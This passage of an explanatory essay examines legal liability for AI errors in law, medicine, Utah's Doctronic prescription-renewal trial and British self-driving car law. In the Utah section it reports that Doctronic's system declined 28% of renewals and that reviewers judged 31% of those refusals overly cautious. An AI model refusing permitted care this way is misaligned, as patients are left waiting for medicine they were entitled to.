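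Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools. If the fall is real, deterrence is probably not the main reason. Lawyers have not stopped using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More accurate tools could also encourage lawyers to check less.

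Nobody knows how many fake citations go unnoticed. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, searched millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations and found no spike. One of their explanations is that people also miscite cases, so such a search turns up many ordinary mistakes. Their result makes it hard to use the number of court decisions as a measure of the problem.

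English prosecutors have continued to make this mistake since *Ayinde*. In October 2026 the High Court ruled on a decision to prosecute a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. A senior prosecutor's written reasons for continuing the case cited a nonexistent case three times, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not affected the outcome. The headline of Rose (2026), *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, shows that this was not the prosecution service's first fictitious case there.

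### Why responsibility is easy to assign

Courts have little trouble deciding who should answer for an invented case, because somebody signed the document and the duty not to mislead the court is much older than AI. Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes, requires no knowledge of how the software works and gives a definite answer, so a lawyer who cites an invented one could almost always have avoided doing so. By contrast, an engineer checking a stress calculation needs a second method, and the pilots of Air France flight 447 had to diagnose a fault while their aircraft was climbing towards a stall.

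Opposing lawyers also help enforce the duty. They have good reason to look up the cases cited against their client, which is how Haringey's solicitor discovered the fake citations in *Ayinde*.

### Real cases and bad reasoning

Looking up a cited case can confirm that it exists, but not that the lawyer has described it accurately. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that his corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Somebody had to read the decisions to discover this, which takes perhaps an hour, compared with a minute to look up a case.

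Lawyers may also misunderstand what their software has checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought her AI platform was connected to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and verified its own citations. It did not, and eight filings cited non-existent authorities. Tools that do search a legal database before answering can still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer versions may do better.

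The hardest mistakes to find involve no false statements. Suppose a company sues a former employee for taking its client list, and her lawyer asks an AI system to draft a defence. Every case cited in the draft is real and accurately described. The defence is that the list was not confidential, but the draft omits a much better argument, that the clause in her contract is unenforceable. A database search won't reveal the omission. To notice it, the lawyer has to work through the problem herself, which may take nearly as long as writing the defence.

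The company's lawyers will not point out the omission, because it helps them, and the judge may never notice it. The employee could sue her lawyer for negligence, but she would have to learn about the missing argument and show that it would have improved her chances. Courts have therefore developed detailed practice on invented citations, which are the easiest mistake to detect, though a client may lose more from a mistake that nobody finds.

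The problem is worse for lawyers who supervise others. Suppose a partner is responsible for eight lawyers, each of whom uses AI to produce four 15-page documents a day. At two minutes a page, she would need 16 hours to read the 480 pages they produce daily. She can make sure that software or a junior colleague has checked every citation, but she cannot judge the reasoning in every document she approves.

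Testing a sample, as Opinion 512 allows for contract summaries, would help her estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but it would not show whether the defence had left out this employee's best argument. Sampling works much better for large numbers of similar documents than for arguments that depend on the facts of one case.

### The human in the loop or the fuse

In the *Law Gazette*, which covers solicitors in England and Wales, Akber Datoo compares a lawyer in this position to a fuse, which burns out when the system fails but does not direct the current. Datoo, who runs a legal technology company and sits on the Law Society's council, thinks the usual assurance of a "human in the loop" is often insufficient. In his view, lawyers are not really exercising professional judgement if they cannot question an AI system's output or lack the time or authority to challenge it. His fuse resembles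 Elish's moral crumple zone, except that he thinks some clients choose the arrangement. He calls it a deliberate allocation of liability when a client relies on a system that needs a named professional to answer for it.

He connects the problem with *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a case about conducting litigation, which the law in England reserves for authorised people. The High Court held that an unauthorised employee could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. The Court of Appeal was more permissive, holding that an unauthorised person may carry out the tasks on a solicitor's behalf as long as the solicitor remains responsible for them and makes proper arrangements for direction, supervision and control.

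*Mazur* concerned human employees. Datoo asks what would happen if an AI system chose the next procedural step, wrote the document and filed it, while a solicitor gave it only a nominal review. The solicitor might no longer really be conducting the litigation, although her name would still be on the file. On this reasoning, too little control could make the arrangement unlawful even if the work contained no mistakes. The Court of Appeal left regulators to decide how much supervision is enough, and the SRA is reviewing its guidance. Datoo wants the guidance to specify how much review AI-generated work needs and what records firms should keep.

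The comparison with a fuse fits some lawyers better than others. A partner who approves 480 pages a day can usually take on less work or hire more reviewers, and she shares in the profits if she does neither, so holding her liable is not very unfair. A junior solicitor whose firm sets her targets has much less control over how carefully she reads. *Ayinde* gives courts a way to distinguish between the two, because the High Court said it would ask what a firm's leaders had done as well as who had signed.

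### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has considered whether lawyers should have to tell the court when they use AI. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), proposed declarations mainly for AI that generates evidence, and none for uses such as transcription or spell-checking. Lawyers would not have to declare that AI had helped with a legal argument if the document named the lawyer who took professional responsibility for it.

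Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the council kept to that position in its final report, published in October. The council recommends that witnesses to the facts declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, so that the evidence remains in their own words. Expert witnesses would have to disclose enough about their use of AI for the other side to test their evidence. The council also wants a practice direction (official instructions on court procedure) to bring together the existing rules on checking AI output and the penalties for misuse. The committee that writes the civil courts' rules would have to draft it.

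Treating witnesses and lawyers differently makes sense. The court needs a witness's own memory, which nobody can check in a database. A legal argument is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, and a declaration that AI had helped would not show whether anyone had read the cases. Naming a responsible lawyer does not show that either, so the practice direction could go further and require the named lawyer to confirm having read every authority cited. Some American courts have moved in this direction. One recent rule change, which the UNC Law Library describes, requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately.

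A confirmation of that kind would address invented and misdescribed cases, but not missed arguments. The council's working group also had no remit to consider people without lawyers, who account for most of the American decisions in Charlotin's database. They have no licence to lose, and many cannot tell a good legal argument from a bad one. The council recommended considering guidance for them "as a matter of urgency".

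## Doctors and the dispute over who answers for clinical AI

When a medical tool misses a disease, the doctor and the tool's maker can each argue that the other should have found it, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case can seldom blame anyone else. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on such a dispute in May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, reproduced on FindLaw.

### The HeartWise case

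Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic and had licensed a heart-screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

Clinic staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise employees in Austin, who entered them into the company's software. The software compared the results with set protocols and labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise looked at the results before the report went back to the clinic.

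One of the tests was an ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. A technician at the clinic took the measurements, and the software classified them as normal. Saylor later testified that, as far as he knew, HeartWise never received the images, and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. Saylor did read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and found it normal. Of the family's two medical experts, one accepted that a doctor could read it as normal, and the other, a cardiologist, thought the recording so poor that he would have repeated it.

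In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson. She advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner also in effect gave him a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle, which had disturbed his heart's rhythm.

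His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise for negligence. She also accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud over the program's advertising. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and she appealed.

HeartWise argued that it had no duty to diagnose anyone. Its licence left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The company compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders, interprets and acts on. Alicia Sampson replied that HeartWise knew doctors would rely on its reports and could foresee that a mistake might injure a patient. She cited an earlier Alabama case about a child electrocuted by a vending machine at a motel. The distributor had a contract only with the motel, but the court let a jury decide whether the distributor was liable for the death.

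The Supreme Court agreed that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. Based on the licence, it found that HeartWise would be responsible only for entering the measurements wrongly or putting inaccurate protocols into the software. Alicia Sampson had alleged neither. She had accused the company of misreading the tests, missing the disease and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, and the court held that these tasks belonged to the doctors.

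Her own experts weakened the claim further. The cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. Both sides also agreed that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under the state's medical malpractice statute, so the court held that the company could not be at fault for errors in medical care.

Two claims survived. The negligence claim against the doctors and the clinic went back to the trial court because they had never asked that court to dismiss it. The fraud claim against HeartWise also went back, because a jury could find that the company's website helped persuade Joshua Sampson to choose the clinic.

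According to Justia's summary of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the negligence claim against the developer failed for "multiple reasons", and the company still had to defend itself against a fraud claim. Bettelheim (2026) oversimplifies the case in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* by reporting that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

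### How "the doctor decides" protects the maker

Joshua Sampson never signed the licence, but the court treated it as evidence of what duties HeartWise had taken on, which hurt his widow's case. Because interpretation was the doctors' job, they were responsible for missing the disease, even though the software had labelled the measurements normal. To hold HeartWise liable for negligence, she would have needed to prove a fault in the data entry or the protocols. The software was proprietary, and few families could afford an expert to examine it.

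This adds to the protection Tobey described, which manufacturers already get from having a skilled professional between them and the patient. A developer that writes "the doctor decides" into its contracts can therefore limit its liability toward people who have never seen the contract.

The doctors in this case had real authority. They had the ultrasound images and could have ordered a full echocardiogram or referred Sampson to a cardiologist. They also owned the clinic and had chosen the program, so they do not fit Elish's description of people blamed for a system they barely controlled. But the program made it easy for everyone to assume that someone else had checked the images. The technician took the measurements, the software produced a label and the nurse practitioner passed it on. Saylor reviewed the report, but no one had judged whether the heart in the images looked healthy. Whether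 that was negligent was for the trial court to decide.

HeartWise told patients in its brochure that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but it said in court that the program did not diagnose. Fraud law can punish such a contradiction if the patient relied on the advertising. One judge thought the evidence of reliance was too weak, because Sampson had written on his form that he heard about the clinic from his sister. A patient whose hospital has bought an AI system will usually have seen no advertising for it, so a fraud claim would be of little use to her.

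According to the ruling, HeartWise's software only compared numbers with protocols. A newer system that reads the images and writes "no sign of disease" does some of the work the Alabama court assigned to doctors. Its maker would find it harder to argue that interpretation was never its job, but could still point to a clause giving doctors the final decision.

### The AMA's positions in 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants doctors to keep the final decision, and for some time it has also wanted to limit their liability. In November 2023 its board approved principles on AI that covered liability, among other topics. Medical Economics quotes the association's promise to keep working to ensure that physician liability for using AI "is limited and adheres to current legal approaches". In *For health AI to work, physicians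 and patients have to trust it*, the association objected to a federal nondiscrimination rule because doctors could face penalties for relying on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results.

In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not decide autonomously. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, said AI "cannot replace physician judgment". The policy opposes insurers using AI in place of a doctor's review when they decide what to cover. The AMA also promised to work with regulators and developers on standards for testing AI tools that help with clinical decisions and showing the evidence behind their recommendations, so that doctors can understand and evaluate them.

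The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists conditions that the AMA wants legislation to impose on AI in health care. A tool would have to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". Its safety data would have to be open to audit, and it would be subject to appropriate liability rules. The AMA also holds that an AI system cannot have a physician's licence, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests.

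On 29 October the AMA published a framework for liability. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that it gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, on the ground that patients are safe only if each is accountable for its own part. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses if somebody sues. A vendor with enough bargaining power can use such a clause to make a hospital or medical practice pay for harm that the vendor's software caused.

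In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association wants the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, to be liable instead of the doctor facing a malpractice claim. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA would hold organisations responsible for harmful errors that result from products they require doctors to use.

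### The final say and the shield

In June the AMA insisted that doctors direct the AI, and five months later it asked that they not be held legally liable for some of the results. These positions look inconsistent. An airline captain has both authority and responsibility, but the AMA seems to want doctors to have only the authority. The AMA's own *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* lists accountability and clinical judgement among the profession's lasting responsibilities.

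The AMA responds that doctors do not always have the final say in practice. A hospital may require its doctors to use a tool they would not have chosen. Legal and medical experts also worry that software that sorts patients by urgency may rank a seriously ill patient too low without the doctor knowing. A system may also make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to check.

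These are good reasons for a shield in the cases they describe. A doctor who never learns that the software has misjudged a patient has made no decision about that patient. She could still be answerable for what she knew and did, but not have to pay compensation. The hospital decided to require the software, and holding it liable would give it a reason to test the product before buying it. In these cases, the AMA's two positions are compatible.

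The proposed shield goes further than these reasons justify, because it would cover any doctor who used a product as intended. For many tools, including Harrison.ai's report-drafting system, the intended use includes a doctor's review. A radiologist who signs a draft without reviewing it has not used the system as intended, so the shield would not protect her. If she reviews the draft competently and still misses a tumour, existing negligence law should protect her. The shield would mainly save her from a lawsuit she ought to win, which still matters a great deal to a doctor facing years of litigation.

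A legislature's definition of "as intended" would also matter. If it required a competent review, courts would have to judge whether the review was competent, much as they do in an ordinary malpractice case. If opening the draft and approving it were enough, the law would protect the kind of signature that defenders of human judgement object to.

The AMA's reasons would not have applied to the doctors in the Alabama case. Nobody made them use HeartWise, and they could have checked the ultrasound because the images were in their own clinic. The cardiologist's evidence also suggests they used the program on a patient it was not suitable for.

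If Sampson had been 55 and the doctors had used the program as intended, a shield might have removed the claim against them. The court's reasoning would still have defeated the negligence claim against HeartWise, leaving his widow with only her fraud claim. Compulsory insurance would not have helped, because an insurer pays only if the company is liable. A law that shields doctors therefore also has to make somebody else liable, under rules that a patient can realistically use. The AMA asks for both, but a legislature could pass only the shield.

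The June policy could also make the November shield less necessary. If a system shows which blood test it relied on and when the laboratory took the sample, the doctor can see whether the result is out of date and decide accordingly. It is then reasonable to hold her responsible if she ignores the date.

### Replies from hospitals and industry

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform. The hospitals argue that many of these systems are "black boxes" whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, so hospitals may be unable to find the flaws. They agree with the AMA about developers but do not accept its other demand, that a hospital should answer for a tool it has made compulsory.

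The hospitals' argument is reasonable for hidden defects but weaker for mistakes in how they use a product. Hospitals choose which patients the system assesses and how much time doctors have to check the results. They also hold the later diagnoses that show which diseases the system missed, so a developer cannot monitor accuracy properly without a hospital's help.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals and device makers therefore disagree about how closely companies should have to monitor their products after sale. The FDA could settle only part of this disagreement, because it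 regulates software that counts as a medical device, and much of the AI in health care does not.

Developers make essentially the same argument HeartWise made in Alabama, that a company supplying a tool does not examine the patient and cannot control what the doctor does with the result. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are moving the other way and holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. He added that it can be hard to prove fault inside an opaque model or to divide responsibility when several companies built it. The Alabama ruling illustrates the difficulty of proof and how little the trend helps a patient who cannot identify the fault.

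### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

American juries decide many malpractice cases, so a doctor's legal risk depends partly on what ordinary people think of doctors who use AI. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested this on 1,334 American adults. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682) on a scan.

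The researchers randomly divided each group into five. One version of the story did not mention AI. In two versions an AI system had also missed the problem, and in the other two it had found it. Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. These are the percentages who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
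| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and misses 1 in 100 of the scans it calls clear | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged her much more harshly when the AI had found the problem. An AI that agreed with her did little to protect her from harsh judgment, since the small differences from the version without AI could easily be due to chance.

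When participants in the brain bleed case learned that half of the system's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points. In the cancer case, information about errors lowered that share by less than six points, which could be due to chance with roughly 135 people in each group.

The error rate matters because a radiologist has to decide which of the system's alarms to reject. Suppose it flags 40 scans out of 1,000, and 20 of the alarms are false. She should reject those 20. If she also rejects a real one, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the system flagged the bleed and she dismissed it, and the jury may never hear about the 20 alarms she correctly rejected.

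The participants read short stories and answered individually. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, which could reduce or increase the effect. The experiment also covered only radiologists who missed a disease, not those who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery.

The results still reveal a problem with the AMA's shield. It addresses injuries caused by an AI product, so a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation can argue that it applies. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation has no such argument and would face an ordinary malpractice claim before jurors who are likely to hold the AI's correct answer against her. Under such a law, a cautious doctor would do best to agree with the AI whenever she was unsure, and the judgement that the AMA wants to preserve would gradually disappear.

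A legislature could avoid this by protecting both doctors on the same terms, provided each had considered the recommendation carefully and had a medical reason for accepting or rejecting it. Requiring companies to disclose performance data, as the AMA demands, would also help because it would give the doctor's lawyer error rates like those that made such a difference in the brain bleed case.

### Diagnosis and treatment

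Parsons and Rodman (2026), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, argue that doctors must own treatment decisions even if AI diagnoses better than they do. In their view, a doctor need not always be the best judge of what is wrong with the patient to be responsible for deciding what to do about it.

A formula from medical decision theory helps explain why the two can be separated. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered when a doctor should treat a disease that the patient may not have. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is true when p is above H/(B + H).

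Suppose an AI system estimates a 30% chance that a patient has a blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners could save her life but might cause serious bleeding. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold for treatment is a 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, chance of a clot, so the doctor should treat. For a patient who has recently had a brain bleed, the harm might be as great as the benefit. The threshold is then 50%, so the same 30% estimate is a reason to wait for another test.

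The AI system may estimate p better than any doctor. B and H depend partly on medical facts, which software can also estimate, and partly on what the patient cares about. One patient may accept a risk of bleeding to avoid a small chance of sudden death, while another fears disability more than death. Somebody has to learn the patient's priorities and explain how they affected the decision. The case for having a human decide is therefore stronger for treatment than for reading an X-ray.

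One objection to making doctors responsible for the decision is that an AI system could also ask patients what they want and calculate the best treatment. If patients were satisfied with the conversation and lived longer, there would have to be another reason for the decision to belong to a doctor. One is that a patient may want somebody who has accepted responsibility for her care and will have to face her if it goes badly. This benefits many patients, but perhaps not someone who only needs a routine antibiotic or who cannot get a doctor's appointment at all.

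Another difficulty is that treatment depends on diagnosis. A doctor who prescribes the correct drug for a disease the patient doesn't have still harms the patient. If she is responsible for the treatment decision, she needs some basis for trusting the diagnosis, such as evidence of how the system performs on similar patients. In the Alabama case, the doctors accepted results from a program that the opposing side's cardiologist considered wrong for a 29-year-old. They could have asked whether the program was meant for him even if they could not outperform it.

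Parsons and Rodman's position could give legislatures a more precise rule than one protecting doctors from liability if they use AI as intended. A doctor would not be liable for an error in the AI's diagnosis that she had no practical way to detect. She would remain liable for relying on a system unsuited to the patient, and for choosing a treatment without considering the patient's circumstances and wishes.

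### Moving liability to those who design and approve

A 2026 article in the *Medical Law Review* proposes moving liability towards those who design and approve the systems. A doctor who misreads a scan harms one patient, but a flaw in widely used software can harm thousands, and only the developer can correct it for all of them. Having to pay for the harm gives the developer a reason to find the flaw, and it can spread the cost across its customers by raising prices.

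Holding the people who approve a system liable is more complicated. In a hospital, these are the managers who decided to buy it. They can compare products, test one on their own patients and refuse to use it, so they often have more choice than the doctor who has to work with it. Regulators also approve products, but courts rarely make them pay damages for approving something dangerous. If courts did, a regulator might protect itself by rejecting useful products, and the delay would harm patients.

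Official approval can protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that once a device has passed the FDA's most demanding review, patients generally cannot use state law to claim that its design was unsafe. Most AI devices reach the American market through an easier process that does not usually give their makers this protection. Stricter FDA review might prevent some injuries, but it might also make it harder for patients who were still injured to sue. A legislature that wanted to move liability towards developers would have to address this conflict.

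It would also have to change what patients must prove. The Alabama court was willing to consider HeartWise liable for inaccurate protocols, but Alicia Sampson had no evidence that they were inaccurate. A law that made developers liable for defects would not have helped her unless it also required the company either to disclose how its software performed on patients like her husband or to prove that the software had worked properly.

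## Utah prescriptions and British self-driving cars: laws that take the person out

Utah's trial of automated repeat prescriptions and Britain's legislation on self-driving cars both let a machine act without a professional deciding each case, and both make a company responsible for the result. In the Alabama heart-screening case, HeartWise defeated the negligence claim largely because interpreting the tests was the doctors' job. A company whose system makes the decision cannot easily use that defence.

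### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

American law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe or to renew a prescription that has run out. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules for one company to test whether the rules should change. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the terms for the AI company Doctronic. Although the agreement is titled a draft, the office, the state's licensing division and the company signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's service opened to patients in January 2026.

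A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks whether the drug still works and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. If her answers conflict, her case is complicated or the database shows a different dose, it must pass her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

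The original list had 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. It included statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets.

The licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to its terms. The division also relaxed some rules on remote medicine. For example, the system does not have to keep a medical record that the patient can obtain, although Doctronic promised to log every decision for review.

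Another clause protects Doctronic's doctors. Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the division will not discipline her merely for being the named prescriber if she relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, describes the named doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and the licensing standards that apply to her as "untouched". These statements are hard to reconcile. Once the system works without prior review, the doctor may never see the case. It is fair not to discipline her for a decision she didn't make, but the patient then learns very little from her name about who made it.

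### From full review to sampling

Under the original terms, a doctor had to approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy. Doctors would check renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and from then on only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter by requiring doctors to approve 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Prescriptions for contraceptives therefore don't count towards the 250 for blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

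Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

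That leaves about 30 in every 1,000 recommended renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information the system had gathered. In the final phase, a 10% sample would catch about three of them, after the prescriptions had gone out. The sample so far is small, and most of these disagreements may be harmless. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, added that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

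Utah has been stricter with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement with the state uses the rate at which doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. If the state measured both companies the same way, Doctronic's published figures would fall short of Legion's thresholds.

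Doctronic's system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and the reviewers considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but it would probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would have stopped. The published agreement rates come from the more cautious version, so reviewers would need to measure them again after such a change.

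The trial appears to be continuing. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, and any extension requires a new decision, according to the state's FAQ. On 27 October 2026, a few days after that term ended, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) described Doctronic as still testing prescription renewals in Utah, which suggests that the state had extended the agreement. In the latest detailed account, from about seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. Either the state or the company can end the trial at any time.

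### Who pays for a bad renewal

The agreement suspends enforcement by the licensing division and leaves the patient's right to sue unchanged. But Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued. The state now says in its FAQ that companies in these trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

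Unlike the Alabama court, which had started from the wording of HeartWise's licence, Utah officials looked at the work the system does and told the company to change its terms to match.

Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves. The agreement signed in 2025 doesn't list this duty, so the state may have added it later. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Doctronic had bought a policy that, according to the company, holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. Patients have less security when a company insures itself, because they can recover only what the company can pay.

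An insurance policy doesn't determine when the company is liable. The health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says judges haven't yet decided this, mainly because few such claims have reached them. A patient might argue that the system fell below the standard of care expected of a doctor, or that it was a defective product, but would still have to prove one or the other.

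### The doctors' objections

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was running, and argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision because a patient's condition, side effects and other medicines may have changed. The AMA has raised similar concerns. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

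The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. That was true, but it defends only that phase, and the trial is designed to move on to one in which a doctor no longer reviews every renewal.

In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chairman, Alan Smith, gives the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The May memorandum addressed this risk by proposing that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of three such drugs. Patients who reported any would be referred to a doctor, and all patients taking these drugs would have to see one after about 90 days.

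The state's memorandum also contains a stronger reply to the board, which had described how doctors should handle renewals. In practice, according to the memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already supply up to 30 days of some medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber. If so, the decision that Doctronic's system replaces was often little more than a signature.

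Officials conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys have got worse. Officials considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's health record or give her a free appointment with a doctor. They instead recommended that the company encourage these steps and record why patients decline, because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor and a strict rule might shut them out.

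Perrone also reports a complaint about the trial's supervisors, who were five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The office has since set up a working group with the medical board, which now gives its views on new proposals. Utah has also approved a system that diagnoses and treats mild acne, and the slides for the board mention about 40 more proposals.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament wrote a permanent scheme into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whereas Utah suspended its rules by contract for a year. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. If it needs someone to watch, that person is still legally the driver. The Act would therefore not have protected the safety driver in Uber's test car in Arizona, whose job was to watch the road.

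The government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself. It judges the vehicle against published safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and remains responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the car runs a red light, nobody is prosecuted for careless driving. Instead, the regulator can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, make it put things right for people it has harmed, or suspend the authorisation.

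The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. He commits no offence because of how it drives, but he keeps a driver's other duties. He must hold a licence and be sober and otherwise fit to drive. He must also insure the car, keep it roadworthy, report accidents and make sure that children wear seat belts.

He must also take over when the car issues what the Act calls a transition demand. The rules for these demands address the kind of sudden handover that the crew of Air France flight 447 faced. The car must give him enough time to take control, and it must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with the situation if he does not respond. His immunity ends when that time runs out, even if he has not touched the wheel. How fair this is will depend on how much time regulators require, since someone who has been reading for an hour may be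 slow to understand the road ahead.

Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must then oversee each journey and respond to problems, such as a breakdown on a motorway. The authorised company is still responsible for the driving, and the people inside are only passengers.

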